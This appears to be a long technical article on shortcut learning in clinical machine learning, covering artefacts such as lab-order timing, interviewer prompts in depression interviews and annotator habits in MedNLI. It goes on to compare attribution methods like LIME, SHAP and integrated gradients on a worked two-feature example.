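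In some datasets, the inputs define the label. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) examines models that screen for autism using two public questionnaire datasets, in which a rule based on the questionnaire score produces the label. A model that receives the answers only has to reconstruct the rule. Attribution could actively mislead here, because it would give high scores to questions about autistic traits, which a clinician would find reassuring. Only someone who knows how the label was made would recognise the leak, so the paper recommends that researchers evaluate questionnaire answers separately from demographic features.

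### The timing of laboratory orders

The largest study of laboratory orders, *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), examined how much of the information in a blood test comes from the result and how much from the circumstances in which it was ordered. It used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals from 2005 and 2006 to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later.

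For each of 272 tests, the study compared simple statistical models that all included age, sex and race. One model added the test result, and another added only the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. At least one of these additions improved the prediction for 174 tests, and for 118 of those, the timing predicted survival better than the result did. Whether a test was ordered at all was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. An order usually went with a higher risk of death, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, it went with a lower one.

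Agniel and colleagues use the white blood cell count as an example. An abnormal count can indicate infection, leukaemia or bone marrow failure, so one would expect patients with normal counts to do better.

| Normal count, unusual timing | Three-year survival | Abnormal count, ordinary timing | Three-year survival (low count / high count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am | 85.4% | 4 pm | 93.0% / 91.4% |
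| Sunday | 87.8% | Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | at least a year after the last count | 97.4% / 95.3% |

A test ordered at an unusual hour suggests that a doctor was worried. Part of the effect of the hour arises because early-morning tests mostly come from inpatients, but the association remained after Agniel and colleagues accounted for setting. They also acknowledge that some of it may be biological, since some laboratory values change over the day.

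The advantage of timing over results depends a good deal on repeated tests. When the models used only one test per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104. Once an earlier test was available, the interval between the two became the best predictor for 76 of 210 tests, against 56 for the result. The models were deliberately crude, and one that was also given the patient's diagnoses and drugs would probably gain less from timing.

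Agniel and colleagues found the effect by comparing models with different inputs, without using an attribution method. They don't treat the timing as a defect to remove. For 148 of the 210 tests with a previous measurement, the best model included the timing. However, they warn that a model built this way may be useful only at the hospitals it comes from.

A more recent study, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, applied a similar check to a neural network that uses 39 routine laboratory tests to predict complications within two years in patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. The network reached an average AUROC of 0.734. A control model that received only the number of measurements and the time they spanned, without any test results, reached 0.649. The control model achieved nearly two thirds of the full model's improvement over chance.

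The researchers nevertheless conclude that their model relies on the test results and not on the pattern of test ordering. When they shuffled which test's values went into which input, the AUROC fell to 0.57. Shuffling leaves the number and dates of the measurements unchanged, so a model that relied on those alone would have kept its score. The drop is good evidence that the full model uses the results, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the number and dates, since shuffled values could well disrupt a model that uses both.

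In an attribution analysis, the researchers also blanked out one laboratory test at a time and recorded how far the AUROC fell. The results made medical sense, since glucose mattered most for diabetes and estimates of kidney filtration mattered most for kidney disease. But blanking out glucose leaves the dates of the blood draws in place, so the analysis could not measure what the model learned from their schedule. The researchers needed the control model to measure how useful that schedule was.

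Similar questions arise for *foundation models*, which researchers train on large collections of records and then adapt to many tasks. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to imitate a foundation model. They found that numerical values and the time between an event and the prediction contributed more than the medical codes, but they did not test whether that time reflected illness or hospital routine.

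### Data sources in disease histories and X-rays

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) describes Delphi-2M, a foundation model that predicts rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. Its developers adapted the architecture of GPT language models to sequences of diagnoses and trained it on data from 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a large British research database. The paper reports that explainability methods revealed clusters of related diseases and biases that the model had learned from its training data.

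Databases that combine several kinds of record are particularly prone to such biases. Suppose that some participants have linked hospital records, others have only self-reported data, and sepsis appears almost exclusively in hospital records. A diagnosis that typically comes from a hospital then indicates that the database includes the participant's hospital records, which would also contain a later case of sepsis. The model can learn to predict more sepsis after such a diagnosis, even if the two diseases are unrelated. An attribution method would give the earlier diagnosis a high score for sepsis, which would look exactly like a medical finding. To recognise it as an effect of the data source, a researcher has to know where each diagnosis came from and check whether high scores cluster by source.

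Delphi-2M was also tested on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark, with its parameters unchanged. Such a test can expose reliance on recording patterns specific to the British data, but is less likely to do so for patterns that both countries share, such as sepsis appearing more often in hospital records than in patients' own reports.

The study of cancer complications contains a simpler example of a group effect. For metastatic disease, the model's AUROC was 0.73 across all patients, but only 0.61 among those with myeloma and 0.64 among those with ovarian cancer. In the ovarian cancer group, 27.5% of patients had one type of metastasis on record, compared with 1.2% in the myeloma group, so the model could improve its overall ranking by inferring which cancer a patient had. The cancer type is a fact about the patient, not an artefact, but inferring it doesn't help an oncologist, who already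 knows it. The researchers noticed the effect by scoring the two groups separately, which requires no attribution.

The best-known example of a source effect comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), in which Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. The networks could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, and models for pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from a hospital that had not supplied training data. Heatmaps, the equivalent of token scores for images, highlighted the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture to distinguish left from right. Testing across hospitals revealed the loss of accuracy, while the heatmaps helped to explain how a network could recognise the hospital.

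Later studies of medical images have found other shortcuts, including digital watermarks on X-rays and the chest drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Drenkow and colleagues note that researchers found these by inspecting the images directly. Like a late billing code, a drain appears only after somebody has made the diagnosis. Source effects can also survive attempts to standardise the data. Drenkow and colleagues resized and cropped 25,331 photographs of skin lesions to the same dimensions, and could still recover an image's original height and width. Those measurements can indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from, much as the features in the mammography contest indicated the ID range.

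## Cases in clinical notes and interview transcripts

An identifier or a billing code has its own field, so a researcher can plot it or leave it out. In notes and transcripts, artefacts are mixed in with the patient's details and often consist of ordinary words, such as an interviewer's question or a paragraph that a doctor copied from the previous day's note. Researchers have found several of these artefacts by giving a model only a part of the text that shouldn't be enough to predict the label.

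### The interviewer's prompts in DAIC-WOZ

DAIC-WOZ (the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz) is the most common dataset for detecting depression from interviews. It contains 189 English conversations with Ellie, an animated interviewer. A person in another room controls Ellie using a fixed list of 191 prompts, ranging from full questions to "uh huh" and "that's great". The labels come from a questionnaire on which participants rate their own symptoms. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) points out that these labels are screening scores, not diagnoses.

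Some published models use only the participant's words. Others also use Ellie's prompts, and these have tended to score higher. Their developers argued that the questions supply context for the answers. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) suspected that the prompts gave the models a shortcut, and trained separate models on each side of the conversation. They used a Longformer, a transformer for long documents, and a graph network that links words to the interviews they occur in.

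They measured performance by the F1 score. For one group, such as the depressed participants, it is

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors)

where "correct" counts the members of the group that the model identifies, and "errors" counts both the members it misses and the outsiders it includes. The scores below average the F1 of the depressed and the control group. The evaluation set had 12 depressed participants and 23 controls, so a program that called everybody healthy would score 0.40. The error counts follow from the published scores for each group.

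| Input | Longformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| participant's words only | 0.72 (9 errors) | 0.85 (5 errors) |
| Ellie's prompts only | 0.84 (5 errors) | 0.88 (4 errors) |
| both, counting a participant as depressed only if the two models agree | 0.79 (6 errors) | 0.90 (3 errors) |

Burdisso and colleagues obtained the 0.90 by deliberately exploiting the prompts, and it was the highest score anyone had reported on this dataset from text alone. But the evaluation set is so small that the difference between the two graph networks, 0.85 against 0.88, comes down to one interview. The experiment shows that a model can compete with the best text-based systems without using any of the participant's words, but it doesn't establish that the prompts are more informative than the answers.

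To find out why, Burdisso and colleagues used the graph network, which gives every word a probability of indicating depression. They marked the words with a probability above one half and plotted where these occurred in each interview. The marked words were scattered throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's prompts they were concentrated in a short stretch after the midpoint, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. A Longformer trained on only the second half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.84, the same as with all of them, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60. With the participants' words, the scores were much closer, at 0.67 for the first half and 0.73 for the second.

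In one interview from this stretch, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. The participant says yes, and Ellie then asks how long ago that was and whether the participant still goes to therapy. The graph network classified this person from four questions, which did not include the one about the diagnosis. That makes sense, because Ellie may ask anyone whether they have been diagnosed, but her follow-ups depend on the answer. "How long ago were you diagnosed?" shows that the participant said yes, even after a researcher has deleted the participant's side of the transcript.

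The prompts therefore carry some real information about the patient. That information is of doubtful value for screening, though, because a screening tool is meant to find people whose depression nobody has noticed yet. A model that depends on these follow-ups would work best on people who already have a diagnosis, and would need an interviewer who follows Ellie's script.

### Replications on other interviews

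*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ and two more datasets, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS. E-DAIC is an extension of DAIC-WOZ with a fully automatic interviewer. ANDROIDS contains Italian interviews with 52 controls and 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression, and its interviewers were told to say very little.

| Dataset | Longformer: participant / interviewer | Graph network: participant / interviewer |
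|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | 0.79 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 / 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.62 |

On the same 35 DAIC-WOZ development interviews as before, the Longformer's advantage from the prompts was 0.02, or one interview, down from 0.12 in the first study. Watawana and colleagues also chose each model's settings by its development score, which makes that score too optimistic. On the 47 test interviews, the graph network's scores fell by about a quarter or more with either input, and the Longformer did better with the participant's words than with the interviewer's. They suggest that a model that takes account of context may be less prone to the shortcut. On the E-DAIC test set, however, the Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and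 0.40 with the participant's.

On E-DAIC, the graph network concentrated on a few prompts, including "Do you still go to therapy?" and the follow-up "Do you feel therapy is useful?". No human operator chose the questions, so a script that branches on the participant's answers seems to be enough to create the shortcut.

The scores on ANDROIDS are by far the highest and the least well explained. The graph network relied on questions about the participant's family, work and past week, but the study doesn't establish why those questions should separate patients from controls. The interviewers may have known which participants were patients and spoken to them differently. Speech recognition software, which can introduce its own artefacts, also produced the transcripts for ANDROIDS and E-DAIC. In one E-DAIC excerpt, a participant describes coping with difficult emotions and the interviewer replies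 "Thanks for watching!", which the software probably added.

A reasonable argument for using the prompts is that an answer such as "yes, I have" means very little without the question. Neither study trained a single model on both sides of the conversation, so neither shows how much of the published models' advantage came from context and how much from the shortcut. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) nonetheless lists the prompts among the known biases of DAIC-WOZ and describes their effect as shortcut learning.

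### Examiners and transcribers in dementia research

Most research on detecting dementia from speech uses the Pitt corpus, in which people describe a drawing of two children stealing cookies while their mother washes the dishes. An examiner encourages the speakers to continue. *Is There Anything Else?* (2025) counted how often the examiners spoke and compared Pitt with a Wisconsin study that used the same picture.

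| | Examiner's turns, dementia | Examiner's turns, control |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 6.10 | 3.16 |
| Wisconsin | 0.82 | 0.75 |

In the Pitt corpus, the number of examiner turns alone is somewhat predictive of the diagnosis, although patients and controls took the same number of turns (about 13.5). Examiners spoke most to the people with the lowest scores on a standard cognitive test, presumably because these people needed more help.

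Deleting the examiner's lines might not solve this, because encouragement also changes what the patient says. Someone who hears "anything else?" several times will talk for longer, and longer texts tend to repeat more words. In the study's statistical model of Pitt, the link between vocabulary and dementia depended on how many turns the examiner took. As the examiner's turns increased to ten, the predicted probability of dementia rose from about 0.5 to nearly 0.95 for speakers with a less varied vocabulary, but fell slightly for those with a varied one. Some of what researchers regard as the language of dementia may therefore reflect how the examiners ran the test, though the data are observational and can't separate the examiner's influence from the severity of the illness.

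The Pitt model correctly classified 67% of held-out Pitt transcripts but only 50% of a balanced set from Wisconsin, which is no better than chance. One possible cause is the examiners' habits. Another is that the Wisconsin labels came from a word-fluency test rather than a clinical diagnosis.

Including the interviewer's turns doesn't always help a model. *Leveraging Prompt Learning and Pause Encoding for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2024) used ADReSS, a subset of the Pitt corpus balanced for age and sex, and got better results from the participants' words alone than from transcripts that included the interviewer.

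The transcriber is a second possible source of artefacts. Pitt transcripts follow a convention called CHAT, in which [/] marks a repetition, [//] marks a correction and &-uh marks a filled pause. These symbols record how the patient spoke, though they look like formatting. Farzana, Deshpande and Parde (2022), in *How You Say It Matters*, counted 238 tagged repetitions and corrections among the ADReSS participants with dementia and 127 among the controls. When they deleted the repeated and corrected words, a classifier's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 78.7%. They had already stripped the tags from every transcript, so the drop shows that the patients' hesitations helped the classifier but leaves open whether a model would exploit the symbols.

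In *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?*, Jiang, Zhou and Parde (2026) tested the symbols by training a small language model with and without them. The training data combined Pitt with a corpus of conversations that has no such symbols. With the symbols, F1 was 0.79 on Pitt and 0.84 on the conversations. Without them, it was 0.78 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the symbols are a genuine sign of dementia that transfers between corpora. But the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, and the version with symbols also had different instructions, which included a glossary of the symbols and advice on using them for diagnosis.

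The data may have a larger problem. Jiang and colleagues list 1,044 Pitt samples from patients and 247 from controls, and describe the task as picture description. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, count only 306 picture descriptions from patients and 243 from controls, and note that only patients did the corpus's other three tasks. If Jiang and colleagues' samples include those tasks, a model could identify many patients by recognising the task, for example from a retold story.

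Liu and colleagues studied the sound of the Pitt recordings. A model given only the silences between words was right 98.9% of the time, apparently because background noise differed between the groups. After noise reduction and volume adjustment, its accuracy fell to 63.1%. Transcripts don't contain the noise, but they come from the same sessions, so a difference in how or where staff recorded the two groups could also affect the text. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, have since found transcription artefacts among the tokens with high attribution scores in a dementia classifier, alongside words about the picture.

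### Annotators' habits in MedNLI

The artefact in MedNLI arose when doctors wrote sentences for the dataset, whereas in the earlier cases it arose while somebody was talking to a patient. MedNLI tests *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one statement (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Each premise comes from the medical history in a MIMIC-III note. For each one, doctors wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one definitely false and one that might be true. For a premise about diabetes, these might be "the patient has a chronic condition", "the patient has normal blood sugars" and "the patient is obese".

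*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018) reported that a classifier reached an F1 of 61.9 out of 100 on MedNLI without access to the premises, which should be necessary to classify the hypotheses. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) confirmed the result with a simple text classifier that was right on 62.6% of the test pairs, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It also identified which of the doctors' habits were responsible.

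To write a false statement, the doctors often negated the premise or declared the patient healthy, and 83.8% of the pairs that fitted this pattern were contradictions. For a statement that might be true, they tended to suggest a common cause or risk factor, such as smoking, and 57.8% of the pairs with a probable cause were labelled neutral. For a true statement, they often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "antibiotics" for a named drug, but this was a weaker clue, with 45.2% of such pairs in the expected class.

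No single term accounts for much of the shortcut. Even the most predictive ones, such as "normal creatinine" for contradictions, each occur in less than half a percent of their class's training examples. An attribution method would give a high score to a different medical phrase in each example, and none of these phrases would look like an artefact. A researcher can see the pattern only by comparing many examples or removing the premise.

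Herlihy and Rudinger also separated the easy pairs from the difficult ones by repeatedly training 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data and setting aside the pairs that these usually got right. On the difficult test pairs, their original classifier's accuracy dropped to 40%, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common label. Some drop was inevitable, since the procedure selects pairs that simple classifiers get wrong. More surprisingly, the classifier did worse when it also received the premise, scoring 51% on the full test set. A classifier this simple probably can't compare two sentences, so the patient history in the premise only diluted the clues in the hypothesis.

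### Duplicated text in hospital notes

Electronic records make it easy to copy yesterday's note into today's, and doctors do so often enough that the practice has a name, "note bloat". The copied paragraphs were true when first written and may still be, but the number of times they appear is an artefact of copying.

*"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* examined how duplicated text affects four prediction tasks in a public database of hospital records. Two methods of removing duplicates both found large amounts of repeated text. Removing it usually did little harm to the models and sometimes improved them significantly. The researchers also added duplicates to notes that a trained model had classified correctly, and some of the predictions became wrong even though the notes contained no new information about the patient.

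This could happen in a model that averages over the text. Suppose one sentence in a note contributes +2 towards a prediction of death and another contributes −1. The average is +0.5, so the model predicts death. If a doctor pastes the second sentence in three more times, the average becomes (2 − 4)/5 = −0.4, and the model predicts survival.

The experiment shows that the models are sensitive to repetition, but not that they use it as a shortcut. For repetition to be a shortcut, the amount of copying would also have to predict the outcome in the training data. It might well, since a longer stay gives doctors more opportunities to copy, but flipping predictions with added text doesn't test this. Attribution could also understate the influence of a copied paragraph by dividing it among several copies, each with a modest score.

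### Alcohol, smoking and inferred drug use

Tokens can be misleading without being artefacts. Hospital notes often have a social history section that covers alcohol, tobacco and drugs. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on extracting a patient's drug use from these sections as current, past or none recorded. It examined false positives, in which a model reported drug use although the note recorded none.

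| Model | Patient drinks or used to | No record of drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| the same model with three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, trained on the task | 32.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters, with three examples | 62.8% | 46.9% |

Smoking had a similar effect on the Llama models but hardly any on Qwen, which made false reports in about 53% of notes whether or not the patient smoked.

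A mention of alcohol is clinical content, and a model that estimated a patient's risk of drug use could legitimately take it into account, since people who drink may well be more likely to use drugs. But the task here was to report what was in the note, so the correlation is irrelevant. A false entry can also remain in a patient's record, which is why Sakib and colleagues concentrated on this type of error. They suspect that the models learned the association during general training on text, because it was present before the models were given any examples of the task.

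To check whether the mentions caused the errors, Sakib and colleagues removed them. When the large Llama model was given no examples, this lowered the false positive rate for patients who drink from 66.2% to 55.2%. The mentions had some effect, but removing them closed less than a third of the gap between drinkers and others. Something else in these notes must account for the rest, perhaps remarks about the patient's living conditions or other habits. The patient's sex may also matter. Among patients who drink, the same model wrongly reported drug use for 71.2% of men and 53.7% of women, though the study doesn't show whether the model was responding to sex itself or to other differences between the notes.

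Changing the instructions helped more than removing the words. Sakib and colleagues got the largest drop by asking the model to reason step by step, but its false positive rate for drug use among patients who drink was still 33.8%. The rate fell to 40.7% with an explicit warning not to infer one habit from another, and to 45.5% with eight examples instead of three.

### A useful header in discharge summaries

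A format marker can also help a model find the right evidence. Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai (2019), in *Improved hierarchical patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes*, trained a neural network on MIMIC-III to predict a patient's main diagnosis at discharge. The network processes each note in order, and they had first trained it to predict the next word in clinical text. For comparison, they also trained a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

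Kemp and colleagues then applied integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, to several discharge summaries. The network's highest attribution scores consistently fell on the medical terms that followed the phrase "discharge diagnoses". In each of their examples, the diagnosis also appeared elsewhere in a less relevant context, such as a remark that the patient had "no family history" of diabetes. The network responded only to the mention after the header, while the bag-of-words model responded to key terms throughout the note.

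Deleting such headers as a precaution could therefore make a model worse. "Diabetes" under "discharge diagnoses" refers to the patient, while under "family history" it refers to a relative, and a model needs the header to tell them apart. The network's top prediction was correct for 67.1% of patients, versus 59.2% for the best bag-of-words model, but the attribution examples can't show how much of that improvement came from headers. Kemp and colleagues selected a handful of summaries and did not test what happens when the header is missing or worded differently. The network might have trouble finding the diagnosis at a hospital whose template says "final impression" instead.

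The task also matters. A network that copies the diagnosis from under its header is useful for assigning codes to a finished record, but it predicts nothing the doctor didn't already know. Kemp and colleagues also predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of a stay, before anyone has written a discharge summary. On that task, the network and the bag of words performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.880.

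## How attribution methods score a token

Take the earlier model with two features, a file prefix *A* and a clinical finding *C*:

log-odds of disease = 2.944*A* + 1.386*C*

Suppose a patient's file has the prefix that usually accompanies disease (*A* = +1), but the finding points away from disease (*C* = −1). The log-odds of disease are 2.944 − 1.386 = 1.558, or a probability of about 83%. This formula is short enough to see that the prefix outweighed the finding. A language model has millions of weights and no comparably short formula, so researchers use attribution methods to estimate what each token contributed.

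Most of these methods compare the record with a version that lacks the token, which requires an assumption about what that version looks like. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the scores.

### Occlusion

The simplest method is to hide one token, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko described it in *Explaining classifications for individual instances* (2008).

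score of token *i* = *f*(record) − *f*(record with token *i* hidden)

Here *f* is the model's output, which can be a probability or the log-odds. In the two-feature model, setting a feature to 0 hides it, because it then adds nothing to the sum. Hiding the prefix lowers the log-odds from 1.558 to −1.386, so the prefix scores +2.944. Hiding the finding raises the log-odds from 1.558 to 2.944, so the finding scores −1.386.

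On the probability scale, the two scores do not sum to the features' combined effect. Hiding the prefix lowers the risk from 82.6% to 20%, a score of +0.626, and hiding the finding raises it to 95%, a score of −0.124. These scores sum to 0.502, but the two features together raised the probability by only 0.326, from the 50% the model would give with neither. The effect of one token on the probability depends on which others are present, and occlusion tests each token only with all the others in place. It can therefore also miss a token that has a duplicate elsewhere in the record.

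Occlusion needs one run of the model per token, plus one for the intact record. The user chooses what replaces a hidden token and how many tokens to hide at a time.

### LIME and the newsgroup headers

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many tokens at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier without access to its internal workings. It makes thousands of copies of a text with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model *g* that predicts the output from which words are present, by minimising

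sum over copies of (similarity to the original) × (*f* − *g*)²

Each word's score is its coefficient in *g*. The similarity weights make *g* most accurate for texts close to the original, and a limit on the number of words in *g* keeps the explanation short.

The two-feature record has four versions. The model's probability is 82.6% with both features, 95% with the prefix alone, 20% with the finding alone and 50% with neither. If these versions have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, LIME gives the prefix +0.591 and the finding −0.159. With equal weights, the scores are +0.538 and −0.212. LIME's scores get closer to occlusion's as the version with neither feature gets less weight. If LIME explains the log-odds instead of the probability, the scores are +2.944 and −1.386 whatever the weights, because the model is linear in the log-odds.

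The user has to choose the number of copies, the similarity weights and the number of words to report. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a classifier that distinguishes newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but when they used LIME to explain one of its predictions, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Deleting the headers would not have been enough, because the classifier also picked up the names of people who posted often.

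To find out how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject and compared the original classifier with one trained without many of the suspect words.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the held-out posts would have chosen the worse of the two classifiers, but most crowd workers who saw explanations of both chose the better one. In another experiment, crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw ten posts per round, each with ten influential words, and marked the words they thought the classifier should ignore. Retraining without those words improved accuracy on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total for each sequence of workers.

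This is among the easiest cases for an auditor, because "Host" plainly has nothing to do with religion. Crowd workers would be much less likely to remove "normal creatinine", one of the phrases behind the shortcut in MedNLI.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. For a record, one starts with every token absent and adds them one at a time. A token's score is the change in the output when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

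score of *i* = sum over *S* of [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *d* is the number of tokens, *S* is a set of tokens that doesn't include *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those tokens are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before *i*.

Two features can be added in two orders. The prefix raises the probability from 50% to 95% if it is added first, and from 20% to 82.6% if it is added second. Its score is the average of these increases, 0.450 and 0.626, which is +0.538. The finding lowers the probability by 0.300 if it is added first and by 0.124 if it is added second, so it scores −0.212. Unlike the occlusion scores, these two scores add up to exactly 0.326, the total increase from 50% to 82.6%.

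*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods based on Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given definition of an absent token, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores must together account for the whole output, an absent token must score zero, and a token's score must not fall if the model changes so that the token contributes at least as much in every context.

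The price is computation. With *d* tokens there are 2^*d* subsets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP approximates the scores by fitting a linear model to altered copies, as LIME does, but derives the weights from the Shapley formula. A copy that keeps *k* of the *d* tokens gets the weight

(*d* − 1) / [(number of ways to choose *k* tokens) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

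so copies with nearly all or nearly none of the tokens count most.

SHAP usually fills in an absent feature with values from a set of reference records. For a linear model with independent features, the score is then simply

weight × (the patient's value − the average value in the reference records)

When all the training records serve as the reference, *A* and *C* both average 0, so the scores in log-odds are again +2.944 and −1.386. Suppose an analyst instead takes the reference records from the same desk as the patient's file, and they all have the prefix. The average of *A* is then 1, and the prefix scores 2.944 × (1 − 1) = 0. Of these reference patients, 95% have the disease, so the average of *C* is 0.54 and the finding scores 1.386 × (−1 − 0.54) = −2.135. The explanation no longer shows that the model relies on the prefix, even though the model hasn't changed.

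Another choice is whether the filled-in values should depend on the features that are present. The *interventional* version ignores any connection between them. The *conditional* version fills in a missing finding from patients with the same prefix, and a missing prefix from patients with the same finding. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, but several of their practical methods assume that the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing dispute over which version is better. Some critics object that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and others that the interventional version runs the model on combinations that never occur in real data.

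The conditional version can give a nonzero score to a token that the model never uses. If a model uses only the finding, with log-odds of 1.386*C*, the interventional version gives the prefix a score of 0. In the conditional version, the prefix on its own raises the expected log-odds by 0.749, because it suggests that the patient probably has the finding. Once the finding is known, the prefix adds 0. The prefix's score is the average of these two contributions, +0.374. The interventional version is therefore safer for a shortcut audit, even though some of its test records will look odd.

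### Gradient times input

The methods so far treat the model as a sealed box. Researchers who have access to its weights can calculate the *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes as an input value changes. They multiply it by the value itself:

score of *i* = *xᵢ* × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*

Gradient-based attribution extends a practice from linear models, where analysts multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what drove a prediction. Baehrens and colleagues (2010) and Simonyan and colleagues (2013) published early gradient-based explanations. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, scores all the tokens at once, so the method needs very little computation.

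In the two-feature model, the gradients of the log-odds are 2.944 and 1.386, and the scores are again +2.944 and −1.386. For the probability *p*, each gradient is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.144 for this patient, so the scores are +0.423 and −0.199.

Now suppose that the finding also points to disease, and the model predicts disease with a probability of 98.7%. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks to 0.013, and the prefix's score drops from 0.423 to 0.038. The prefix has the same weight in the model as before, but the probability is so close to 1 that a small change in any input hardly moves it. An artefact that pushes the predicted probability close to 1 can therefore receive a score near zero.

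Using the log-odds solves the problem here, but a deep network can also flatten out internally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a small network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. For an input of 2, the gradient is zero and so is the score, although the input is the only reason the output isn't 0.

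### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients* to deal with this flattening. The user chooses a baseline record *x*′ that represents the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual record, calculates the gradient at many points on the way, and averages:

score of *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × average of ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* along the line

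The average includes the stretch where the output was still rising, even if the output is flat at the end of the line. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the record and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using this property, which they call *completeness*, to check the calculation. They typically needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5%, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Gradient times input is the same as taking a single step from a baseline of zero.

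With a baseline of *A* = 0 and *C* = 0, the gradients of the log-odds are constant along the line. The prefix gets a score of (1 − 0) × 2.944 = +2.944, and the finding gets (−1 − 0) × 1.386 = −1.386. The scores add up to 1.558, the log-odds of the 83% prediction. They would show a doctor that the only medical evidence in the record counted against the disease, and that the model predicted it anyway because of a file prefix.

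All five methods give these same scores in log-odds if 0 stands for an absent feature. In probabilities, they differ:

| Method | Prefix | Finding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.626 | −0.124 | 0.502 |
| LIME, with unequal weights | +0.591 | −0.159 | 0.432 |
| Shapley values | +0.538 | −0.212 | 0.326 |
| Gradient times input | +0.423 | −0.199 | 0.224 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.616 | −0.290 | 0.326 |

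Every row shows the model's reliance on the prefix. But even in a model with just two inputs, the prefix looks five times as important as the finding under occlusion and only about twice as important under integrated gradients.

The baseline can make a bigger difference than the method. These are the integrated gradients scores for the same prediction, in log-odds:

| Baseline | Prefix | Finding | Sum |
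|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 0, *C* = 0 | +2.944 | −1.386 | 1.558 |
| *A* = −1, *C* = −1 | +5.889 | 0 | 5.889 |
| *A* = +1, *C* = +1 | 0 | −2.773 | −2.773 |

The second baseline is a patient with the same finding whose file has the other prefix, so the method attributes the whole difference in score to the prefix. The third is a patient from the same desk with the opposite finding. Both files have the same prefix, so it receives no attribution. All three rows are correct for their own baselines, but an auditor who used only the third would miss the shortcut.

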